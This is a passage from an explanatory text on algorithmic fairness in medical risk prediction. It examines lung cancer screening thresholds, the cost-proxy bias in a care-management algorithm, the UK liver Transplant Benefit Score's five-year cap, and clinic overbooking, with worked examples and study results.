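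Some researchers would rather use a risk model to choose whom to screen. Coots and colleagues applied one, the Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, to participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of CT scans. They used the recommended threshold of 2%, then calculated the thresholds that would give each group the same decision rate as White participants, or give all groups a false negative rate (the share of cancers missed) of about 15%.

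| Group | Decision rate at 2% | False negative rate at 2% | Threshold for a 62% decision rate | Threshold for a 15% false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Hispanic and Asian participants qualify at almost the same rate, but the model misses a much larger share of the cancers among Hispanic participants. The false negative rate depends on what share of cancers occur in people below the threshold, which can't be determined from the decision rate. Equalizing either the decision rate or the false negative rate would mean lower thresholds for Hispanic and Asian patients and higher ones for Black patients, who have the highest risks.

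### The case against equal rates

Coots and colleagues think doctors should use neither set of group thresholds. Their argument is consequentialist, meaning that they judge an algorithm by its effects on people and not by its inputs or by statistics about its decisions. They argue that when care is not in short supply, the threshold should be the risk at which the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. Patients above that threshold should expect to gain from the action and patients below it should expect to lose, so moving the threshold for a group in either direction makes some of its members worse off.

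In the two-group example, the threshold is 50%, so a needless treatment does as much harm as a useful one does good. If the doctors equalize the decision rates by treating 500 patients in each group, both groups are worse off. In group A they must add 300 patients at 20% risk, of whom 60 are sick and 240 are healthy, for a net loss equal to the benefit of treating 180 sick patients. In group B they must turn away 300 patients at 80% risk, of whom 240 are sick and 60 are healthy, and the net loss is the same.

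A 2% threshold for lung screening implies that the benefit of scanning one person with cancer equals the harm of scanning 49 people without it. Among 1,000 people at 1.2% risk, 12 have cancer and 988 do not. The benefit of screening them all would offset the harm of 12 × 49 = 588 needless scans, leaving a net harm equal to 400 needless scans. Among 1,000 people at 2.6% risk, the benefit would offset 1,274 needless scans but only 974 would occur, so withholding screening forgoes a net benefit equal to 300. Those are the extreme cases, and at 1.9% the net harm is only 50 per 1,000 people. Coots and colleagues make a similar point about diabetes screening, where switching models mostly changes the advice for people close to the threshold, who have little to gain or lose.

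Who loses depends on which rate the planner equalizes, and at what level. Matching every group to the White decision rate leaves White patients' threshold at 2%, so the losses fall on the other three groups. Equalizing the false negative rate raises the White threshold slightly as well, so some patients in every group lose. A planner could instead lower the other groups' thresholds until they reached the Black decision rate of 74%. Nobody would then lose a worthwhile scan, but many more people with a risk below 2% would get a scan likely to harm them.

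The argument is strongest for Black patients. Black men have the highest lung cancer death rate of any group of men in the United States, and equal rates, set as Coots and colleagues describe, would deny scans to some Black patients who stand to benefit. Even someone who cares more about the worst-off than about total benefit would have reason to object to that. But the conclusion that one threshold serves every group best rests on several assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt each one in lung cancer screening.

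### If the score is not the true risk

The argument holds only if the predicted risks are correct in every group. Feng, Guida and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 641,830 Americans with a history of smoking in *Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models*. For Black participants, 11 of the models predicted fewer than 75 cancers for every 100 that occurred.

Suppose a model predicts 75 cases for every 100 that occur among Black patients, at every level of risk, and is correct for White patients. A Black patient with a score of 1.5% then has a true risk of 2%. To screen everyone whose true risk is at least 2%, doctors would have to use a score threshold of 1.5% for Black patients and 2% for White patients. These thresholds would move in the opposite direction from the ones in the table, where Black patients' threshold rises. Correcting the model would be better, since it would make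 separate thresholds unnecessary and give patients an accurate estimate to discuss with their doctors. Until then, a single score threshold would require Black patients to have a higher true risk than White patients to be screened.

In *Addressing algorithmic bias in lung cancer screening eligibility*, Manful, Mercaldo and colleagues (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion from Coots and colleagues. They compared ways of selecting people for screening, using data on 52,667 adults with a smoking history in the Southern Community Cohort Study, 65% of them Black. Over 15 years, 1,689 participants developed lung cancer. Most existing guidelines and models selected a smaller share of the Black participants who developed lung cancer (46% to 73%) than of the White participants who did (72% to 80%). Neither using uniform risk thresholds nor leaving race out of the models removed the gap.

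Thresholds tailored by race nearly closed the gap. Sensitivity was 71% to 73% for Black participants and 72% to 74% for White participants, and false positive rates were about 50% in both groups. Manful and colleagues conclude that race-aware approaches are necessary. Their sensitivities alone can't settle the dispute, because a gap in sensitivity can come from a model that underestimates Black patients' risk or, as in groups A and B, from a correct model and a different spread of risks. A lower threshold corrects the model's error in the first case, but in the second it includes people who are more likely to lose than gain.

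The two studies also differ on whose cancers the models miss more often. In the trial data, the false negative rate was lower for Black participants than for White participants. Differences between the study populations probably explain much of this. The trial recruited heavy smokers, with a median of 48 pack-years, whereas many Black smokers have smoked far less and still face a high risk. Among Americans aged 50 to 80 who currently smoke, 60% of Black people and 34% of White people have fewer than 20 pack-years.

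*Baseline characteristics of participants in the randomized national lung screening trial* shows that the volunteers also differed from people in a national survey who met the trial's criteria for age and smoking. Of the volunteers, 32% had a college degree, compared with 14% in the survey, and they were younger and less likely to be current smokers. They were also mostly non-Hispanic White, and *Novel risk models based on screening history results*, a 2026 analysis of the trial, cites this as a reason to doubt that its findings apply elsewhere. The percentages that Coots and colleagues report therefore describe the trial and may not hold for American smokers in general. The size and even the direction of any adjustment depend on those percentages, although the logic of their argument does not.

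### If the threshold or the benefit varies

Even with a perfect model, 2% may not be the risk at which benefit equals harm for every patient. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026) start from the principle that the best threshold depends on the patient's characteristics, whereas guidelines commonly use one conventional threshold for everyone. If scans and biopsies did twice as much harm to frail patients as to others, and finding a cancer did both groups the same amount of good, the threshold for frail patients would be about 3.9%.

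Dominitz and Manski measure how badly a decision rule could perform by its maximum regret, which is the most welfare it could lose, compared with ideal decisions, in any situation that might be true. With unlimited data, a correct model used with the correct thresholds has zero maximum regret. If the model is wrong, thresholds that would suit a correct model can be poor choices, so the planner needs to choose the model and thresholds together. This supports using different thresholds for different patients, but not setting thresholds to make group rates equal.

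The people at highest risk may not benefit most either. In an invented example, one smoker is 75, has a 4% risk of dying of lung cancer and would live another five years if screening prevented that death. Another is 55, has a 2% risk and would live another 20 years. If screening prevents a fifth of lung cancer deaths, the older smoker gains 0.04 × 0.2 × 5 years, or about 15 days on average. The younger one gains about 29 days, despite having half the risk. Ranking them by benefit instead of risk would therefore put the younger smoker first.

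The life-years gained from screening model, or LYFS-CT, does this calculation more carefully. The American College of Chest Physicians recommends screening people who would gain at least 16.2 days of life. In *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups*, Young, Katki and colleagues (2025) applied the model to a nationally representative survey of people aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. They compared the single 16.2-day threshold with separate thresholds for each group, set either to make 36% of the group eligible or to achieve 65% of the life-years that could be gained by screening everyone in it.

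| Group | Eligible at 16.2 days | Threshold for 36% eligible | Threshold for 65% of gainable life | Screened per 10 years of life gained, single threshold / 65% of gainable life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 7% | 5.2 days | 6.5 days | 164 / 285 |
| Asian | 9% | 5.6 days | 7.3 days | 158 / 259 |
| White | 20% | 9.5 days | 12.6 days | 127 / 148 |
| Black | 27% | 12.4 days | 13.8 days | 128 / 138 |

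Group differences remain even when benefit is measured directly. With one threshold, Black people are almost four times as likely as Hispanic people to be eligible for screening. With equal eligibility rates, a Hispanic smoker who would gain six days of life qualifies, while a Black smoker who would gain twelve does not. Equality also burdens the groups unevenly. Securing 65% of the gainable life in each group means screening 285 Hispanic people for every ten years gained, compared with 138 Black people, and everyone screened risks a false alarm.

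Young and colleagues agree with Coots and colleagues about the arithmetic but do not draw the same conclusion. They say that choosing between treating people with equal benefit alike and giving groups equal results is a value judgement. They want guideline committees to make that choice and state which measure they have put first. Blume and Aldrich, two of Young's coauthors, also worked on the study that favours thresholds tailored by race.

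### The case for parity

The case for equal decision rates is stronger when the records understate one group's need. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed all of the cases in one group and only two-thirds in the other. A model trained on the diagnoses will predict average risks of 30% and 20%, and a calibration check against the same diagnoses will not reveal the error. A planner who suspected this could insist on equal decision rates, which would match the groups' real need more closely than the model's decisions would. This is a crude fix, because it gives each group the right number of places only if real need is equal, and the places may still not go to the right people. If doctors missed the disease in people who rarely visit a clinic, those people's records will contain little information and their scores may stay low.

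A planner who does not believe that groups have equal need can adjust for the difference. Choi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, divided the share of each group that was eligible for screening by the share that developed lung cancer. Under the 2021 national guidelines, this ratio was 53% lower for African American people than for White people. Choosing people by risk narrowed the gap. The ratio is a fairer comparison than raw decision rates, but it can still differ between groups when the model is calibrated. In the two-group example, it is 20/32, or 0.63, for group A and 80/68, or 1.18, for group B, even though the model predicts every patient's risk correctly.

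Even when a model is correct, its use may be unfair if the facts it describes result from past injustice. According to LYFS-CT, a Black smoker has a 22% higher rate of death from all causes than an otherwise similar White smoker. A shorter life expectancy reduces the days of life that screening can add, so it can make someone ineligible. Part of the difference in death rates comes from poorer access to health care. In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) argue that it may be unfair to withhold a further service from people because of that poorer access.

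Their remedy is "counterfactual eligibility". The model keeps race as an input but makes two estimates of the life a patient would gain from screening, one using the patient's own race in the life expectancy calculation and one treating the patient as White. It uses the higher estimate, so nobody can lose eligibility. Applied to the US population, the method made about 138,000 more African American people eligible, an increase of 13%, and did not change the number eligible in other groups. The people it added would gain an average of 15.5 days by the standard model, just under the 16.2 required, so even a strict consequentialist should count the loss as small.

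Landy and colleagues' figures imply that the proposal would make about 28% of African American people who had ever smoked eligible, compared with 18% of White people and only 6% of Hispanic people. It therefore would not bring all minority screening rates up to at least the White rate, contrary to Coots and colleagues' description. The proposal aims to stop one cause of ineligibility from counting against patients and sets no target for group rates, so the objection that equal rates ignore differences in risk largely does not apply to it.

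Who the method adds depends heavily on which fact it replaces. When Landy and colleagues also treated patients as White in calculating their risk of dying of lung cancer, the method added no African American people, because it left out the higher risk that makes screening worthwhile for them. It added about 271,000 Hispanic and Asian people, who would gain slightly under 14 days on average. A critic could also ask why the adjustment applies only to race. LYFS-CT predicts a shorter life expectancy for people with less education too, which may likewise reflect poor access to care, but the adjustment doesn't change that prediction for a White smoker who left school early.

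Equalizing rates can also reduce accuracy, though estimates of the loss vary with the method. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained models on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, and penalized them for differences between groups' predictions. The penalties nearly always worsened several measures of performance within groups. By contrast, *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, a 2025 study of lung screening, aimed for equal sensitivity in Black and White smokers with a model that nearly matched the AUROC of an established one (0.785 compared with 0.788). But the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it doesn't show whether the people added by the new thresholds would benefit from a scan.

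### Polar and non-polar decisions

Some of this disagreement comes from treating all medical decisions alike. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction polar if one end of the scale leads to a decision that everyone would prefer. A borrower always wants a better credit score and a defendant always wants a lower predicted risk of reoffending, whereas the person making the decision wants an accurate prediction.

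Many medical decisions are non-polar, meaning that the patient has no reason to want a high score or a low one. When a patient is deciding whether to take a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol), she and her doctor both want an accurate estimate of her risk of heart disease. The drug is probably worth its side effects if her risk is high, and probably isn't if her risk is low. Paulus and Kent argue that questions of fairness arise when people have competing claims, so for non-polar decisions it is enough to ensure that the model is not biased against any group. They would include race as an input if it improved the predictions, because an inaccurate prediction helps nobody.

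Polar decisions in medicine come in two forms. In one, patients compete for something that would benefit them all, such as a donor organ, a bed in intensive care or a place on a disease management programme, and each wants to rank high. In the other, a high score brings something unwelcome, such as quarantine, an investigation for child abuse or detention in a psychiatric hospital. Paulus and Kent think an accurate model is not enough in either case, and describe two ways to go beyond accuracy.

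One approach is to control the inputs by leaving out race and its proxies and keeping only variables with a well-established causal link to the outcome. This fits the idea that decision-makers should not classify people by race, but it does not ensure that groups end up with similar shares. Another approach is to control the outputs, for example by using different thresholds for each group. This fits the idea that institutions should reduce inequality between groups, but someone has to judge how large a difference is tolerable, because a formula cannot determine that.

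Lung screening looks non-polar because a scan isn't worthwhile for someone at low risk, which is why Coots and colleagues give unequal screening rates so little weight. But screening can become polar when scans are scarce. If a town's only scanner has a waiting list of several months, smokers who would all benefit are competing for appointments. The same score can also be used for both polar and non-polar decisions. Doctors use estimates of kidney function to choose drug doses, where patients want an accurate estimate, and to prioritize patients for transplants, where they want an estimate that moves them up the list. Paulus and Kent acknowledge that their framework is simplified and that it is not always obvious whether a prediction is polar.

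### When there are too few places

When places are scarce and everyone on the list would benefit, half of the case against equal rates no longer applies. Giving a place to someone at lower risk doesn't harm that person, but it does harm whoever would otherwise have had the place. The threshold also becomes the score of the last patient to get a place, rather than the point where benefit equals harm.

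Suppose a programme to prevent hospital admissions has four places for eight patients. Four of the patients are from the north of a town and four are from the south. The programme has no side effects and cuts most patients' risk of admission by two-fifths, but it helps Patient 1 less because that patient is already so ill.

| Patient | Area | Risk without the programme | Risk with it | Reduction, in percentage points |
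|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | North | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| 3 | North | 45% | 27% | 18 |
| 4 | North | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 5 | South | 35% | 21% | 14 |
| 6 | South | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| 7 | South | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| 8 | South | 10% | 6% | 4 |

A hospital that ranks the patients by risk gives all four places to the north. The reductions add up to 64 points, or 64 admissions prevented if 100 towns did the same. Ranking by benefit replaces patient 1 with patient 5 and prevents 68. If the hospital instead gives two places to each area and picks the patients there who benefit most, patients 2, 3, 5 and 6 get places, and the total is 64 again. Equal places therefore prevent four fewer admissions than ranking by benefit, but as many as ranking by risk, which is the natural way to use a risk model. Patient 4 still has grounds to complain, because patient 6 gets a place and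 benefits less.

Whether equal decision rates reduce the number of people with the disease who get treated also depends on how scarce places are. Suppose the treatment for groups A and B is now harmless, but the hospital can treat only 400 of the 2,000 patients. Of the 1,000 patients at 80% risk, 200 are in group A and 800 are in group B. If the hospital holds a lottery among these 1,000, each has a 40% chance of a place, and on average 80 places go to A and 320 to B. If it reserves 200 places for each group instead, every place still goes to someone at 80% risk, so the hospital still treats 320 people with the disease. But a high-risk patient in group A is now certain of a place, while one in group B has a 25% chance.

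With 1,000 places, the hospital could treat everyone at 80% risk and reach 800 people with the disease. Splitting the places equally between the groups would give 300 of them to low-risk patients in group A, turn away 300 high-risk patients in group B, and reach only 620 people with the disease. Most people who would accept the first trade would probably hesitate at the second, although both follow the same principle.

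None of this justifies a ranking built on wrong scores. A widely used American heart failure score, which hospitals use to decide who goes to intensive or specialist care, predicts a lower risk of dying in hospital for Black patients. Critics fear that this steers care away from them. Coots and colleagues reply that other patients may really be at higher risk and so have the better claim to that care. They also suggest that the Black patients in the data may have been unusually healthy because they had better access to care than most. Because the score might therefore underestimate Black patients' risk in places such as safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor or uninsured people, they warn against using it there.

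In 2021 the average wait in the United States for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and more than half of the candidates on the list could expect to die or come off it before getting one. Coots and colleagues argue against equal screening rates, but they accept that policymakers may want some parity between groups in who receives a kidney, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker White one. They want policymakers to face that trade-off openly. An equation that understates Black patients' kidney function would also move them up the list, but the same estimate guides diagnosis and drug treatment, where an error in either direction can hurt the patient.

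## What if an accurate prediction has the wrong target or the wrong use?

Risk models for lung cancer screening predict the disease that doctors hope to find. Many other models predict something easier to measure than what the decision depends on. Such a model can be accurate for every group and still direct care away from one of them. A clinic can also use an accurate prediction in a way that harms the patients with high scores.

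### Predicting costs instead of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes for people with complex illnesses, who get dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose whom to invite. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

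*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest such algorithms, which predicts how much a patient's care will cost over the coming year. Cost is a proxy target, a quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the one that matters. Here, the one that matters is illness. The cost records were good, so this problem differs from a label error such as a missed diagnosis.

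The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Because the researchers had the scores, bills and medical records, they could check the scores against both cost and health.

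| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both groups. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings, which don't depend on a doctor having entered a diagnosis, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

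To see how this affected places on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps between patients. Whenever a White patient above the cut-off was healthier than a Black patient below it, they gave the place to the Black patient, stopping when the next two patients in line were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure is the study's best-known result, but it isn't a forecast of what a better algorithm would do. The swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm has to predict. They also went in only one direction, so a very ill White patient below the cut-off never took anyone's place.

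### Why a better cost model would not have helped

Care for Black patients in the study cost 12% more on average than care for White patients, but Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that insured patients can still face, including transport, inflexible jobs, childcare, discrimination by doctors and mistrust of them. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor.

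Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for White patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A perfect cost model will give a score of $8,000 to a White patient with four conditions and to a Black patient with five. In general, a patient with a score of s has s/k conditions, where k is the yearly cost per condition in that patient's group, so Black patients will have 25% more conditions than White patients at every score. Making the model more accurate can't close this gap, because the gap comes from the difference in spending per condition.

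The study contains some evidence of this. Obermeyer and colleagues fitted a new cost model to the hospital's own patients instead of a national sample. Only 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial algorithm.

Extra inputs can also do harm when the target is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the care-management case to examine the choice of inputs. Suppose developers add the distance from a patient's home to the nearest hospital. People who live far away probably use less care, so the cost predictions improve. But the new input also lowers the scores of ill people who can't easily get to a hospital, including some who most need a call from a nurse.

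### Training the model on health

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models that differed only in their target. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. None used race as an input. The researchers trained each model on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

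| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome its developers trained it to predict, but none does badly on the others. The choice of target still matters, because the Black share of the highest-risk group almost doubles from the top row to the bottom. A health system that looked only at these measures of performance might miss that difference.

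The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined cost and health, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

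Doctors did little to correct the original score, although the hospital asked them to review everyone above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled as many patients from each score band but picked them at random, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients predicted to have the most conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

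One aim of the programmes is to save money, but even a health system that wanted only to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. The patients who will cost most may offer the largest savings, and the Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But care management mostly prevents emergencies, and it increases spending on things like primary care and help at home. Predicting avoidable costs would also raise the Black share of the highest-risk group.

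Developers may be able to compare targets before they build anything large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares the same three targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and concludes that this sample size is enough to identify the least biased target. Someone still has to think of a better target and have the data for it. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus recommend setting out what causes what before trusting a target. For health costs, this would mean asking how access to care affects spending and how ethnicity affects access, even if nobody has recorded access directly.

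### A liver score that stops counting at five years

A target can also be wrong because it covers too short a time. Since March 2018, the UK has offered most livers from donors who died after a brain injury to named patients on a national waiting list. Previously, each liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's zone, where doctors chose the patient by need. For each liver, the new scheme ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which is how much longer a patient is predicted to live with the transplant than without it.

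The predictions cover only the next five years. If T₁ is a patient's survival in years with the transplant and T₀ is survival without it, then

score = E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)].

Suppose a 30-year-old woman would live another 2.5 years without a liver transplant and 35 years with one. A 65-year-old man would live one more year without it and 12 with it. She would gain 32.5 years and he would gain 11. But the score counts at most five years after the transplant, so her calculated gain is 2.5 years and his is four, and he gets the liver.

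The real score behaves similarly. Researchers modelled it for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. They used synthetic data for some details.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a British score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
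| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

Older patients had almost twice the predicted benefit of younger patients, although their liver disease was no more severe. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to be extremely ill to reach such a score. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not favour either age group when applied to the same patients.

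Predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same in both columns, about 4.3 or 4.4 years out of a possible five. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that it therefore hardly affects the ranking. The score is meant to measure benefit, but it mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a transplant.

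It is less clear that the score is wrong about that. Older people may well die sooner than younger people with equally damaged livers, so equal severity doesn't prove the predictions wrong. But the predictions rest on limited data. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, acknowledges in *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) that the data included few deaths beyond two years, because by then most patients had received a transplant, died or left the list.

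The developers chose five years because longer follow-up was not readily available. In 2015, well before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap would understate the benefit to younger people. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that nobody acted on the warning partly because official explanations mostly covered the inputs, such as age and blood tests, rather than what the score predicted. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned how the score treated people her age from an online calculator that a surgeon's research team had built, and she had no way to appeal.

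### What the scheme achieved, and for whom

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups, as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. If a fair scheme is one that gives everyone the same chance of surviving the wait, the score arguably made allocation fairer. But a death at 30 usually takes away many more years of life than a death at 65, and NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists more life-years as one of the scheme's aims.

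The score may not have caused the fall in deaths. The UK moved from regional to national offering at the same time, which would have helped very ill patients in badly served areas under almost any sensible ranking. The improvement also wasn't steady. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has ranged from 6% to 12% across the periods since the change, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

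The original score also disadvantaged people with liver cancer. It predicted that someone with cancer would survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so people with cancer were rarely at the top. Narayanan and colleagues suspect this happened because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, who may have differed in other ways. This is a prediction error, which better modelling can correct.

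To correct it, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated 14 versions of the score for 1,194 patients on the list in 2018–19. Under the version its working group recommended, people with cancer were first in line for 15% of livers, up from 5% under the original score. The number who died or became too ill barely changed, at 48 instead of 49, but the estimated total patient life-years fell by 5%. The recommended version also gave more livers to older people, who made up a larger share of the patients with cancer.

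| Age when joining the list | Patients | Got a liver in practice | Would get one under the recommended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |

NHS Blood and Transplant noted this effect when it presented the results. The comparison probably exaggerates it, since doctors turn down some offers and the liver goes to someone further down the list. The table also shows that younger adults got livers in the scheme's first year, so it is hard to take literally one liver specialist's statement to the *Financial Times* that people under 45 could never score highly enough for priority. But the table doesn't show how many younger adults got their liver because of the score.

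NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. A wider review followed, and in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), several patient charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the NHS to publish it clearly. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults.

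According to PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review*, the review's draft recommended a score centred on need, with measures of quality of life as well as the risk of death. The score would no longer use age as an unadjusted factor, and patients could appeal against their priority. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would begin. In July 2026, the official web page still named the Transplant Benefit Score as the system in use.

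Removing age from the score would not alone solve the problem the patient group raised in 2015. A 30-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same test results would have similar scores, but the 30-year-old's score would still not count the decades she stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect better data, or adjust the ranking so that the ages of the people who get livers match what society considers fair. Ranking patients by need avoids having to predict survival decades ahead, but it means giving up the aim of gaining the most life from each liver.

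### When a high score brings a longer wait

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so many of them book two people into some slots. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when a clinic uses machine learning to decide who shares a slot. The software predicts each patient's risk of not showing up and puts the highest-risk patients into overbooked slots or the slots right after them.

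A clinic can keep total waiting time down by double-booking the patients who are least likely to come. Suppose it gives the same 20-minute slot to two patients. If each has a 60% chance of coming, both will come 36% of the time, and one of them will then have to wait. If each had a 90% chance, both would come 81% of the time.

But the delay falls only on patients who keep their appointments. In the example, a patient who comes to a shared slot finds the other patient there 60% of the time. If the doctor sees them in random order, her average wait is six minutes, while a patient with a slot to herself may not wait at all. Even if the prediction is perfectly calibrated, the clinic gives worse service to some patients who kept their appointments.

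At the large specialty clinic that Samorani and colleagues studied, Black patients had a higher risk of missing appointments. With state-of-the-art scheduling, they waited about 30% longer than other patients. Perfect prediction would remove the problem, because the clinic would know who was coming and have no reason to overbook. In the care-management case, by contrast, even a perfect prediction of costs would leave the gap in place. Real clinics can't predict attendance perfectly, though, so they have to change how they use the predictions.

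Scheduling software usually minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's overtime and the doctor's idle time. Samorani and colleagues replaced the waiting time of all patients in this sum with that of the racial group expected to wait longest. If that group is Black patients, the software searches for a schedule that shortens their waits, until another group would be worse off than they are. This applies the maximin principle to waiting times.

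On simulated data and the clinic's own data, the new objective removed the racial gap at about the same total cost. The researchers also tried methods that did not use race, but these could not achieve both fairness and efficiency. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single clinic. Any clinic that adopts this approach must also be willing to let race affect when patients are seen. A clinic could also use the same no-show predictions to help patients with high scores, by phoning them the day before or offering them a lift.

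Even when a hospital uses a score to offer help, the help can go to patients who need it less. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a hospital model for predicting length of stay that would have steered case managers, who help to arrange patients' care and discharge, towards better-off patients. A hospital that wants to free beds might send its case managers to the patients it expects to leave soonest. People with a comfortable home and relatives to look after them tend to leave sooner, so they would get the help before a patient who is well enough to leave but has nobody at home. The hospital could keep the model and send case managers to people with long predicted stays instead, but some of them will be there for medical reasons that a case manager can do nothing about.

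### Risk, need and benefit

A score supports fair decisions about who gets help only if patients with the same score stand to gain equally, whichever group they belong to. Write S for the score, A for the group and B for the benefit a patient would get from the action. The condition is

E[B | S = s, A = a] = E[B | S = s] for every group a.

This condition has the same form as calibration, with benefit in place of the recorded outcome. The expected benefit must also rise with the score and be positive for the patients the hospital selects. Overbooking fails this part of the test because it leaves the patients with the highest scores worse off.

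Most models predict risk, and risk and benefit can diverge. The benefit of a treatment that prevents an event is

benefit = risk without treatment × share of that risk the treatment removes.

If the treatment removes the same share of everyone's risk, ranking patients by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit. Otherwise, the two rankings may differ. Among the eight patients competing for four places, five stood to gain more than the patient at highest risk.

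Health systems that use care-management algorithms assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding who will benefit most is a question about cause and effect. Their remedy makes a similar assumption, but a patient with five chronic conditions doesn't necessarily gain more from a nurse's help than a patient with four. They show convincingly that the cost score missed need among Black patients, but they don't show how much a place in a care-management program would have improved those patients' health.

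The liver scheme is a rare attempt to rank people by estimated benefit. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the NHS considered three goals: need, which puts the sickest first; utility, which puts first those who will live longest after a transplant; and benefit. Each goal can put a different person first, as with these three invented patients.

| Patient | Expected years of life without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain | First in line under |
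|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | Need |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | Utility |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Benefit |

Before the scheme began, Allen and colleagues simulated allocating livers by modelled survival on the waiting list alone, by modelled survival after a transplant alone, and by the difference between the two. They chose the difference, based on deaths on the list and years of life. That is evidence for ranking by benefit, but if the simulation counted life-years over the same five years, it could not reveal a problem with the five-year limit.

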